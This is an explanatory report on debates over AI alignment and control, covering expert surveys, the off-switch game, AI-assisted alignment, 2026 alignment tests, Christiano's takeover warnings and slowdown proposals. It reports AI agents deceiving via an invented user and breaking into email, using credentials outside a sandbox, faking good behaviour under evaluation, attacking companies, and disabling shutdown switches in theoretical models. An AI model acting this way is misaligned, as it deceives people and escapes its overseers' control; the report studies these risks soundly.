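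Agar also accuses Bostrom of conflating two claims. He accepts that people could do little to stop a superintelligence that had formed the goal of wiping them out, but he sees no reason to believe that progress in AI is likely to produce one.

The comparison with batteries gives only limited comfort, because a car's range is much easier to measure than whether a machine's goals are good. Companies also sell more cars when they improve the range. Batteries improved because engineers treated them as an unsolved problem and worked hard on them, which is a reason to expect alignment research to succeed, but not a reason to worry less about alignment.

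Yudkowsky and Soares hold the opposite view and expect extinction if anyone builds a superintelligence with current methods. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, sort expert opinion into three groups:

- The dominance doctrine: whoever builds superintelligence first will control it and be able to overpower everyone else.
- The extinction doctrine: people will lose control of it, and will probably die out or lose their power permanently.
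- The replacement doctrine: AI will take over much human work but leave states and economies recognisable.

Amadori and colleagues do not treat concerned optimists as a separate group. They cite Dario Amodei's writing under the first doctrine, list his 10–25% estimate of the risk of catastrophe, which includes deliberate misuse, under the second, and name him as an example of the third. They write that nearly everyone who thinks superintelligence is close agrees that a misaligned one would be impossible to control, but that Amodei and the pessimists disagree about whether researchers will find a reliable way to align a superintelligence in time.

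The estimates that Amadori and colleagues collected range from 0% (LeCun) through 50% (Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks) to more than 95% (Yudkowsky). Most come from a Wikipedia list, and the people on it were not all answering the same question. The estimates show wide disagreement but are very little help in judging who is right.

Concerned optimists also disagree with one another. Amodei runs a company that builds some of the most powerful models. Stuart Russell wants to replace the usual design, in which a machine pursues a fixed objective, and in 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month halt to some AI experiments. Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote one of the essays discussed below, thinks something close to current methods might be made safe enough. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, favours open-source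 development. He and Joel Pitt argued in "Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness" (2012) that developers probably could not guarantee friendliness but could improve the odds.

### A survey of 111 experts

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about the danger from AI. Two-thirds were academics, about 16% worked in industry and about 9% were safety researchers. Field defined AGI as AI that does science and engineering research better than the best human scientists, which is close to the superintelligence discussed in this report.

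| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% |
| People generally overstate the catastrophic risks | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% |
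| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% |

Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that the risks were overstated and that the off switch would be enough. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected it to develop drives of its own. But the clusters are loose. At least a fifth of the experts must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that people overstate the risks, because the shares who agreed with each statement, 77% and 43%, add up to 120%.

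He also asked when people should build AGI. Of those who answered, 23% said as fast as possible, 28% soon, 42% eventually but not soon, and 7% never. If roughly the same people answered both questions, at least 70% wanted AGI at some point and also thought that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. This suggests that hope and worry often go together, but it does not show that 70% were concerned optimists, because none of Field's statements covered whether alignment could be solved.

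Many of the experts knew little about the arguments. Some 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and 21% knew it at least fairly well. Those who knew less were also less worried, so Field suspects that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. But the strongest correlation he reports, between knowing about instrumental convergence and doubting the off switch, accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the answers. People who are already worried may also be more likely to read about the subject. Field had each participant read a short text, such as Russell on alignment, a dramatic account of the near future, or a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Opinions hardly changed whichever text they read, which counts somewhat against his explanation, although people can learn only a little from one short text.

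Only one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, all of them long before the advances of 2026. Of those who replied, 27% thought existing methods could produce AGI, a share that would probably be larger today.

### Learning human values from human data

One reason for optimism is that language models begin by learning from an enormous amount of human writing. Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that a model therefore has some idea of what honesty and helpfulness are before anyone shapes its behaviour. Developers can then reward behaviour that fits these ideas, and the model has a good chance of making honesty and helpfulness part of its goals.

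Yudkowsky and Soares, like Christiano, compare training with evolution, which did not make reproduction people's main goal. Carlsmith finds the comparison misleading on this point because early humans had no concept of a gene, so evolution could not have made them want to spread their genes as such. A developer who wants an honest model can work with the model's concept of honesty.

He adds that fairly simple training on human feedback has produced models that mostly behave well, including in situations somewhat unlike those in their training. He thinks people who treat every strange episode as proof that alignment is hard should also count the many times nothing strange happened. This is fair, but those times are not equally informative, and even a large number of polite answers about recipes is weak evidence of how a model would use real power.

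A model can also know what people mean by honesty without being honest. Human writing describes fraud as fully as honesty, and a model learns about both. Shivaune Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports an example from Paul Christiano's November lecture in Toronto. During an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a Claude agent posted malicious code on a public site, and the software's maintainer stood in its way. The agent invented a second user to argue that its request was reasonable, and broke into the maintainer's email. Any human swindler would recognise these tricks. At the same event, Hinton said that getting a system to produce answers people like does not ensure that it pursues the goals they intended.

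Carlsmith accepts that the motives of future models may turn out to be strange. He disputes what Yudkowsky and Soares infer from this. In his summary, their argument has three steps:

1. Current methods will produce AIs with a tangle of alien drives.
2. What such an AI wants most is a world that people would find worthless.
3. A superintelligent one could take over the world and get what it wants.

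Carlsmith thinks this would be a good argument against building a machine to rule the universe, since even a small flaw in its values could be ruinous if it pursued them without limit. But people only need one that follows instructions and turns down any chance to seize power, and he thinks a system could do that reliably even if its reasons were somewhat odd. He compares it with image-recognition software, which makes mistakes no human would make but is reliable enough for many uses.

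This lowers the standard a great deal, but the refusals of the health ministry's chemist could still leave gaps, just as the officials' bans did. This matters particularly for a system with advanced physical knowledge, because new knowledge would reveal more gaps. Carlsmith grants that his reply does not remove this problem. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares, but he writes that relying on strange minds smarter than ourselves to refuse power "seems extremely dangerous", and he would want to stop relying on them as soon as possible.

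### A machine that is unsure what people want

Russell's main proposal is that a machine should try to give people what they want while remaining uncertain what that is. He is one of the four researchers who worked out a simple case in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). A robot has a plan that is worth some amount, *U*, to a human. The robot wants *U* to be high but doesn't know what it is. It has three options:

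- It can carry out the plan at once and bypass the human, which is worth *U*.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can tell the human about the plan and wait. She switches the robot off if *U* is negative, and otherwise lets it go ahead.

If she always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the other two options. If the robot thinks that the plan might be good and might be bad, waiting is strictly better, because the robot keeps the benefit of a good plan and avoids the harm of a bad one. What it gains over its next-best option is the smaller of two quantities:

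gain from waiting = min(chance *U* is positive × average benefit, chance *U* is negative × average harm)

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) discusses an example of Russell's in which a robot is deciding whether to book a hotel room for a human. As far as the robot knows, the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the robot asks first, there is a 60% chance that she approves, and a booking she approves is worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, so the robot gains 8 on average by giving her the chance to switch it off.

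People sometimes give the wrong answer, rejecting a good booking or approving a bad one. If the human does this a fixed share of the time, asking her is worth 18 minus 26 times that share. If she is wrong more than about 31% of the time, the robot expects to serve her better by not asking. The table shows how this limit changes as the robot becomes more certain of what she wants.

| What the robot believes the plan is worth | Acting at once | Asking a perfect judge | Error rate above which it stops asking |
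|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −5 to 25 | 10 | 10.4 | 4% |
| Exactly 10 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that has learned a lot about someone therefore tolerates far fewer mistakes from that person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving.

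A superintelligent chemist might see the ministry's officials as toddlers, because it would have read a great deal about what people want and the officials could not properly evaluate its designs. If its beliefs about them were correct, ignoring them would be for the best. But people want an off switch mainly for when a machine is confident and wrong, which is when the chemist would have the least reason to let them use it.

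In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the human and the AI each see only part of the situation, so even a perfectly rational human can press the switch at the wrong time. This gives the AI a new reason to disable the switch, and some simple attempts to make the AI more deferential can backfire. Neth adds that an AI might not value learning, or might doubt that it would learn people's real preferences by waiting. *The Veto Variable* points out that an AI with another way to learn what people want could disable its switch first, find out what they want, and then decide what to do.

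All these versions assume a machine that wants to do what is good for the human. If training has given it some other final goal, uncertainty about her wishes gives it no reason to defer to her. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems about artificial agents more generally. They suggest that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they lose something by doing so. The off-switch game shows that a machine can be both intelligent and willing to be corrected, but developers would still have to give it the right kind of uncertainty and keep it uncertain as it learns.

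### Finding flaws in weaker systems first

Developers may not have to get everything right at the start. Agar expects the first AI agents to be good at forming some goals but bad at achieving them, which would give people plenty of chances to correct them. He imagines a machine that studies the causes of cancer and decides to give people the disease. People would soon notice, because it would advise everyone nearby to start smoking and using sunbeds. He adopts Alan Turing's suggestion of building something like a child's mind and educating it, and he thinks engineers would find this easier than parents do because they could rewrite the offending lines of code.

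Modern AI models have no such lines. Their behaviour depends on billions of numbers adjusted during training. When developers see a fault, they usually train the model further and check whether the fault is gone. This check may not distinguish a model that has lost a bad tendency from one that has learned when to hide it.

Carlsmith gives a more up-to-date version of the argument in *Giving AIs safe motivations*. He points out that psychologists work slowly, with few subjects and under strict ethical limits, while AI researchers can put one model in a vast number of situations, changing a single detail each time, and do much of this at computer speed. If a model tries to blackmail someone in a test, they can find out which features of the situation led it to do so. They can also compare its behaviour before and after every change to its training. Carlsmith thinks researchers might soon test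 AIs far more thoroughly than anyone tests people in positions of great trust.

He lists several difficulties himself. Researchers may be unable to tell whether a complicated answer is honest, and they may teach the model to lie by rewarding lies they fail to notice. They may recognise bad behaviour but not know how to get rid of it. The model may be working against them, and they do not understand how it reaches its decisions. Each of these problems would be worse with a system whose chemistry no human could follow.

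### Using AI to align AI

Carlsmith thinks these difficulties call for major scientific progress, and he hopes AI will do much of the work. The plan relies on a period when AI systems can speed up alignment research but cannot yet take over. Researchers would use these systems to find ways to make the next generation safe, and then repeat the process.

Christiano similarly hopes that AIs will find out how to keep a superintelligence under control while they are rapidly improving themselves, though he is gloomier about the alternatives. In an interview by Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he expects better ways of grading AI systems, and of stopping them from exploiting flaws in the grading, to help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

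Trying several approaches could work better than relying on any one alone. If three approaches each had a 40% chance of working and failed for unrelated reasons, the chance that at least one would work would be about 78%. However, they might well all fail for the same reason, for example because nobody can tell whether a mind much smarter than their own is sincere.

In *TasteVal*, Claude Opus 5.5 chose AI experiments more efficiently than the best human experts, so AI can already do some of the necessary work. But the same skill makes AI systems more powerful, so it could shorten the period in which they are useful and still safe. Someone also has to check the results. People can test a proposed honesty test by seeing whether it catches a model deliberately trained to lie. An AI's judgement that its successor is ready to run a chemical plant is much harder to check. A misaligned assistant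 making that judgement could do slightly worse work than it was capable of, or overlook one problem.

### No second attempt

All these arguments allow for some failures. The main objection is that people may not be able to recover from a failure if the system can act decisively in the physical world. Carlsmith calls the difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers can test a system only in situations where bad behaviour would be survivable, but they then have to trust it in situations where it could take control. If it does take control, they cannot retrain it and start again.

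Advanced physical knowledge makes this harder in two ways. A system that knows more can do serious harm in more situations, so developers have fewer in which they can test it safely. They also cannot show it the situation they most want to know about. Carlsmith mentions wanting to know how an AI would behave if someone had really invented nanotechnology. Until someone has, researchers can only describe such a world to the system, which may know enough chemistry to tell that the description is false.

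He does not think the objection is fatal. He is confident that his best friend would not kill him, although the friend has never had a perfect opportunity. He also notes that engineers landed people on the Moon at the first attempt, and argues that an AI has to behave well only in the situations it actually meets, not in every imaginable one.

These examples offer limited reassurance. People have thousands of years of experience with human friends. The Moon landing followed a series of rehearsals, including Apollo 10, whose crew flew to within about 15 kilometres of the surface. An AI might also deliberately behave well in tests, which was not a concern with the Moon. Carlsmith acknowledges that one success would not be enough, because each more powerful system requires a new leap from safe tests to dangerous situations. If every leap had an independent 95% chance of going well, the chance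 of ten good ones in a row would be about 60%. But an early success could raise the later odds by showing that the method works and by providing a trustworthy AI to help with the next leap.

The objection is weaker if a system would need years to gain physical power, because people would have many chances to notice that something was wrong. Agar also expects several AIs to develop at the same time and to restrain any that misbehave, although this requires most of them to side with humans.

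Noticing a problem would not be enough if people could not agree on what was happening. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Gibbs (2026) reports Christiano's fear that an AI system would recruit human allies and set people with different aims against one another. If a government tried to shut it down, ordinary people might not be able to tell whether the AI was causing the trouble or the government was misusing it.

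### The alignment tests of late 2026

Anthropic has measured a large improvement between models in tests described by Help Net Security in "Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior" (November 2026). Anthropic placed its models in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, which it had deliberately made easy to escape. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

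This is the kind of progress that Agar predicted. Mythos 5 had worried Anthropic more than any other model in the security incidents earlier in the year, and within months its successor was crossing such boundaries about a twelfth as often. That rate is still high for a system that works constantly. If a model faced 100 independent situations of this kind and had a 3.1% chance of crossing a boundary in each, the chance that it would do so at least once would be about 96%. This calculation is not a forecast, because a real system would have stronger barriers than the weakened sandbox.

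In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters ("OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports", September 2026). *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

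Optimists can point out that the tests worked, since they exposed a flawed model and the company gave up a planned release. The case also shows that a newer model can be less well aligned than its makers hoped, even when they have strong commercial reasons to want a usable product. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from the case how many faults the tests missed.

Such tests are informative only if a model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. In "How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor" (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that in 96% of cases, an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.2 voiced such suspicions more often than the company's other recent models, and said that this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

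If a model never misbehaves in 1,000 tests that resemble real use, its true rate of misbehaviour is very probably below 0.3%. But if it suspected a test in 960 of them, and would behave well whenever it did, only the other 40 are informative. Those 40 are consistent with a misbehaviour rate of up to about 7% when the model suspects nothing.

That would be bad, but the Institute's figure does not show that it is happening. A model can suspect that a situation is a test without being sure, and it may behave the same way in either case. Suspicion can even make a model behave worse, as in the security incidents, where several Claude models attacked real companies partly because they thought they were in an exercise. Whatever effect suspicion has, developers have to learn how a model behaves when it believes its actions are real, and this is becoming harder to test.

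### Christiano's warning

In the same Toronto lectures, Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (quoted in Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). By a takeover he meant that AI systems would make the decisions, as humans do now, and that a president who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military. He thought many people would probably die. He put the chance of a takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continued as fast as possible.

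He told Patel a few days later that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. He also saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. These figures are reasonably consistent. A constant risk of about 21% a year would produce a 50% risk over three years. If a takeover would require superintelligence, a 10% risk of takeover and a 33% chance of superintelligence imply that he sees a roughly 30% chance that a superintelligence built within the year would take over, and a higher chance if developers take no extra care.

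Christiano's opinion carries weight because he has spent years on the problem and helped invent the feedback training that optimists rely on. He also joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation in September. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he wrote at the time, speaking only for himself, that neither OpenAI nor the industry as a whole was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

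Still, these are one expert's estimates, and he has not derived them from a model that others could check. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that part of what changed Christiano's mind was the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. Those results are a good reason to expect superintelligence sooner, but they are little evidence of whether it would be misaligned, except that researchers have less time to prevent it. Christiano also acknowledged that few people share his view that developers should stop improving their training methods for now.

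He is hard to classify as an optimist or a pessimist. He thinks researchers might solve alignment, and he is still working on it, but he does not expect them to solve it reliably at the present speed.

### Whether full control is impossible

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks that optimists are attempting something impossible. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he observes that computer scientists usually check whether a problem can be solved before investing heavily in it, and that nobody has proved that the control problem can be. He argues that it cannot. In his view, people may be able to make AI safer but never completely safe, and partial safety is not enough when humanity's survival is at stake.

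He deliberately starts with the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He reasons that anyone who could solve this case could also handle the easier ones, and that technology will eventually force people to face it. He agrees that people can fully control a simple program, such as one that plays noughts and crosses, because they can check every line of it.

In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky warns against calling friendly AI impossible in theory, though he is deeply pessimistic himself. That claim covers every mind that anyone could ever design, so a single counterexample would refute it. Yudkowsky also distinguishes a mathematical proof of impossibility from the feeling that one can't see how to do something, and says he has only ever meant the second.

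Another reply is that an impossibility result about superintelligences in general would leave open whether people could build a particular one they could check. Computer science offers a precedent. Mathematicians have proved that no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop running, but engineers still prove useful things about particular programs by writing them in a way that makes the proofs possible. Today's models are not built this way, so the reply helps only if developers change their methods or find much better ways to look inside existing models.

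The two sides also set different standards. Yampolskiy asks for certainty, which people do not have about aircraft, vaccines or their own governments. Carlsmith asks only that an AI turn down the dangerous options it actually encounters, and Goertzel and Pitt hoped only to improve the odds of a good outcome. Yampolskiy would answer that a plane crash does not kill everyone. He is right that the acceptable risk should be much lower when everyone's life depends on it, but that does not mean it must be zero, particularly if a superintelligence could also prevent other disasters.

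If the best anyone can achieve is a system whose goals are probably good, the remaining risk depends on how much damage it could do if they were not. A system with advanced knowledge of chemistry and slightly wrong goals is less dangerous without access to a factory than it would be running one. People who are optimistic about alignment therefore still have good reason to limit what the system can do.

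## Concerned AGI optimists on limiting what the system can do in the world

Capability control is hardest when the system knows more chemistry and physics than the people who set its limits. Many concerned optimists therefore look for protection outside the system, from other AI systems, better defences, controls on materials and extra time, instead of relying on confining a single machine.

### Weaker systems would come first

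In "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky imagines a system that builds molecular machines and overpowers everyone before anybody can respond. In his 2022 reply, "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer", Paul Christiano agreed that people would have very little chance of keeping control if an enormously powerful misaligned AI were already running on a server farm. But he thought the world was very unlikely to get there in a single step. He expected that before any AI could overpower people with nanotechnology, other AI systems would either have killed them in "more boring ways" or have radically advanced human research.

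He argues that developers keep rewarding AI systems for doing impressive things, so training works against any system that holds back, including the kind Yudkowsky often imagines, which hides its abilities until it is ready to strike. A system that can design molecular machines should therefore have predecessors that openly did something slightly less impressive.

If AI improves gradually, a superintelligent chemist would arrive in a world that already had very good AI chemists, and people could use them to examine its designs. Christiano thinks that checking a solution is much easier than finding one in almost every field of research. Trustworthy AI systems could also use up what he calls the "free energy" that a misaligned system would need for explosive growth. For example, they might already have repaired the software flaws it would exploit.

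Christiano also rejects the idea that a responsible developer must use its AI for one decisive "pivotal act", such as preventing everyone else from building a dangerous system. A developer able to do that could also dictate a new world order, and governments would treat that power as a threat to their existence. He thinks many smaller contributions could greatly reduce the danger instead.

The events of 2026 fit Christiano's forecast fairly well. AI systems have solved famous mathematical problems and broken into companies' computers, but none can build a molecular factory. Only one of his two alternatives is good, though, since being killed by ordinary means is no better than being killed by nanotechnology. The weaker systems also have to arrive early enough to be useful, and Christiano thought AI might go from having a large impact to transforming the world beyond recognition within years,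 or possibly months.

### Many services instead of one agent

Eric Drexler questions whether anyone needs to build a single superintelligent agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he describes an alternative called comprehensive AI services. Together, the services could do any task at a superhuman level, including developing new services. Each would have a bounded job, and people would decide which jobs to give them. His example of a safe service is translation. A translation system may need to know a great deal about the world, but that knowledge does not give it any aim beyond translating.

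Engineering design is a harder case, because a machine that plans large projects resembles the dangerous agent in takeover stories. Drexler argues that such work divides naturally into smaller tasks and that human oversight makes the results more valuable. In the health ministry's case, one service could propose compounds, another predict side effects, and a third plan production. A fourth, from a different developer, could check their work for faults. Officials would choose among the results, and none of the services would run the factory.

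This arrangement relies on the services not failing together. Suppose five checkers each catch a dangerous design 80% of the time. If they fail independently, all five miss only about one dangerous design in 3,000, but if they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, they might all miss the same one in five. The checkers could also cooperate against the officials, although Drexler thinks such collusion would be fragile and easy to disrupt.

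He says the approach mitigates the problem of controlling AGI but does not solve it. AI services could help someone build a dangerous agent, or help people with bad intentions directly. Researchers also need to learn when a collection of services might start to behave like an agent.

Drexler also argued that AGI agents offer no compelling value that services could not provide. This looks less convincing now that companies sell AI agents. A customer who wants a job done may not want to approve every step, and someone trying to make money may prefer an agent that finds its own opportunities. Drexler has since said that language models are very different from anything he had anticipated, but that his general model still fits well. People can still choose to divide the most dangerous work among services, even if they use agents for everything else.

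### Safeguards without a central authority

Drexler's services would not stop other people from building something more dangerous. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, a Foresight Institute paper, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann consider how a whole society could protect itself without giving one authority too much power. They regard the dangers of biotechnology as a subset of those of nanotechnology, because biotechnology uses the kinds of molecular machine found in nature. They also regard today's cyberattacks as a small subset of what AGI could do. A world safe from the later dangers would also be safe from the earlier ones, so work on biological and computer security is useful now and good practice for what may follow.

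Inspectors can learn a lot about a nuclear weapons programme from satellites. A dangerous molecular project might need only a few people in a small laboratory, and detecting it could require almost as much monitoring as a surveillance state. Peterson and colleagues compare three kinds of monitoring:

- A government watches everyone, which tends to lead to abuse.
- Everyone can watch everyone, including the government. This restrains abuse but destroys privacy.
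- An automated network watches, and reveals information to people only when it detects something that meets criteria agreed in advance.

They prefer the automated network but expect it to be difficult to build. William Binney, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, tried something similar with a system called ThinThread. It encrypted data about individuals, and officials could read the data only if a judge found probable cause to suspect a serious crime. The agency cancelled it just before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and eventually replaced it with a system that lacked these protections.

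For nanotechnology, Peterson and colleagues revive Drexler's 1986 idea of an "active shield", a network of defences that would detect hostile machines and stop them. Engineers can simulate advanced molecular machines before they can build them, so they would have time to design the shield in public. Countries could then agree to deploy it at the same time.

The shield would need computers that attackers could not break into. Peterson and colleagues say most of the necessary techniques have existed since the 1960s and 1970s, but using them would mean rebuilding software worth trillions of dollars. They hope secure systems can grow alongside the old ones and gradually replace them, as personal computers replaced mainframes, but they are not confident this will happen in time. They expect that after a major attack, frightened organisations will spend more on familiar methods that do not work.

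The shield would also have an "effective monopoly of force", which is hard to reconcile with the aim of spreading power. Anyone who corrupted it could control the world. Peterson and colleagues rely on open designs and on watchers that watch one another to prevent this. Those precautions may be enough against human officials, but a superintelligence would be much better at finding a flaw that all the watchers had missed.

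### Technology that favours defence

A less ambitious approach is to develop protective technologies faster than dangerous ones. Bostrom called this differential technological development in 2002. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, calls his version "d/acc", where "acc" means acceleration and "d" can mean defence, decentralisation or democracy. Examples of such protection include cleaner indoor air, faster vaccine development, early detection of epidemics and more secure software.

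Such defences work whatever the attacker's motives. An air filter can remove a virus from a room whether it came from a bat, a terrorist or a misaligned AI. People do not have to know which virus to expect, but they do need to know what kind of threat to expect, since an air filter does not protect against contaminated water. Defensive technology therefore protects against more unforeseen methods of attack than a list of forbidden methods would, but it can still leave gaps.

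Fire shows how much defence can cost. Nielsen notes that one person can start a fire for free and cause many deaths. He cites an estimate that in 2014 the United States spent $273 billion on fire protection and still lost $55 billion to fire, together about 1.9% of the economy. People developed these defences over thousands of years, and much of the protection is built into buildings. The country can afford this, but protection that cost a hundred times as much would exceed its entire national income.

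### Guarding the physical bottlenecks

Turning dangerous knowledge into a dangerous object requires materials, equipment and somewhere to work. Whether or not an AI system has good goals, suppliers can check who is buying sensitive equipment, laboratories can control access, and factories can require a person's approval before machines make something new.

Nuclear weapons provide some evidence that guarding materials works even after knowledge has spread. The American weapons designer Ted Taylor believed there was a very simple way to make a bomb, and his published remarks led at least two people to develop plausible designs. As far as Nielsen knows, nobody has built one, perhaps because fissile material is hard to obtain.

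This is encouraging, but fissile material is unusually rare and easy to recognise. A superintelligent chemist might find a method that used only common materials, as advocates of molecular nanotechnology hope to do. People could then guard the equipment instead, but only if they knew which equipment mattered.

The protection that physical safeguards offer also depends on the number of attempts. If a dangerous project has to pass four independent checks, each of which stops 70% of such projects, fewer than 1% get through. But if a hundred groups each try once, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 56%. Physical safeguards are therefore much more reassuring when few people have access to the dangerous knowledge, or when a failed attempt leads to an investigation that prevents the next one.

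### How much time a slowdown buys

All these measures take time to put in place, and several leading AI developers now want more time. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing AI development without stopping it. He was worried that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement). He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task.

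Amodei thought earlier calls for a pause made little sense because the models of 2023 were too weak to reveal much about dangerous AI. He compares studying them to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are much more informative. He believes that even an extra year or two spent improving alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced in November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it better from theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. He proposed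 that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic can continue other research during those six weeks, and the next model will benefit from the improved methods.

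A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model. The first two estimates in the table below are Lifland's. The third is from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which uses the same group's model of AI progress.

| Waiting period | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work | Delay to superintelligence |
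|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

Gould and Bostock explain that researchers can keep using their best existing model, which is only slightly worse than the new one. They conclude that these proposals would not gain the year or two that Amodei hopes for. The delay estimates all come from one uncertain model, so they are stronger evidence that the delays would be short than of their exact length.

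Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland could both be right. Six weeks could be half of a company's lead over its nearest rival and still hardly change when somebody builds a dangerous system.

In September the mathematician Olle Häggström compared Amodei to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who offers to slow down to 50 when he should stop. After the November essay, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50, which would make the offered slowdown much smaller. The 14-day wait may still be useful as practice, as Lifland suggests, because companies and governments will find it easier to lengthen a waiting period that already exists.

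### What waiting costs

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that delaying superintelligence would also do great harm, because about 170,000 people die every day and a superintelligence might cure their diseases and reverse ageing. He compares building one to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when:

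(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years, the limit falls to about 33%.

That calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it. If safety research is making progress, it may be better to wait. Suppose the risk of dying from the launch starts at 20% and research removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year, while one person in 40 dies annually from other causes. With an immediate launch, a person has an 80% chance of surviving. After three years, the risk is down to about 10%, and the chance of living until the launch and surviving it is about 83%. Waiting a fourth year slightly lowers this chance, because the additional deaths from other causes outweigh the gain in safety.

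In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best strategy is often to move quickly until AGI exists and then pause briefly before full deployment, because researchers would learn most once they had the actual system to study. For a superintelligent chemist, this would mean testing it before giving it access to a laboratory or factory. It would have to be securely contained during the pause, because it might be able to persuade someone to release it.

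These results depend on counting only people alive now. In the example, the best launch date still carries a one-in-ten risk of killing everyone. Someone who also cared about possible future generations would usually wait much longer. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom stresses that he has left out this perspective and that it matters for deciding what would be best overall.

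He also lists ways a pause could go wrong. Work might move to secret military projects or less careful countries. Enforcement might require a dangerously powerful government. If computers and methods kept improving during the pause, capabilities could jump suddenly when it ended. These are good reasons to design a pause carefully, and some also apply to a slowdown.

### Racing safely or not racing

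In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, the physicist Max Tegmark divides people who worry about AI into two camps. People in Camp A think superintelligence is inevitable, so their own company or country should build it first and safely. People in Camp B think nobody should race to build it. Members of both camps signed a 2023 statement about the risk of extinction. In 2025 Tegmark invited the heads of all the leading American AI companies to sign a statement against building superintelligence under present conditions, and none signed.

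He says Camp B would still allow powerful AI tools for science and medicine. It wants binding safety standards, like those for new drugs, that a superintelligence would have to meet before anyone could build it. Camp A tends to prefer voluntary commitments.

The division shows that people can agree about the danger and disagree completely about what to do, but it fits some of them badly. One person who replied to Tegmark wants strong international coordination, but also wants safety research for a world that races anyway, and does not think a responsible company should stop on its own. Similarly, Amodei wants laws to slow the whole industry but considers a halt infeasible and undesirable. Lifland would pause as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement, because he thinks making the risk very small will take many years and the US lead over China is much shorter than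 that.

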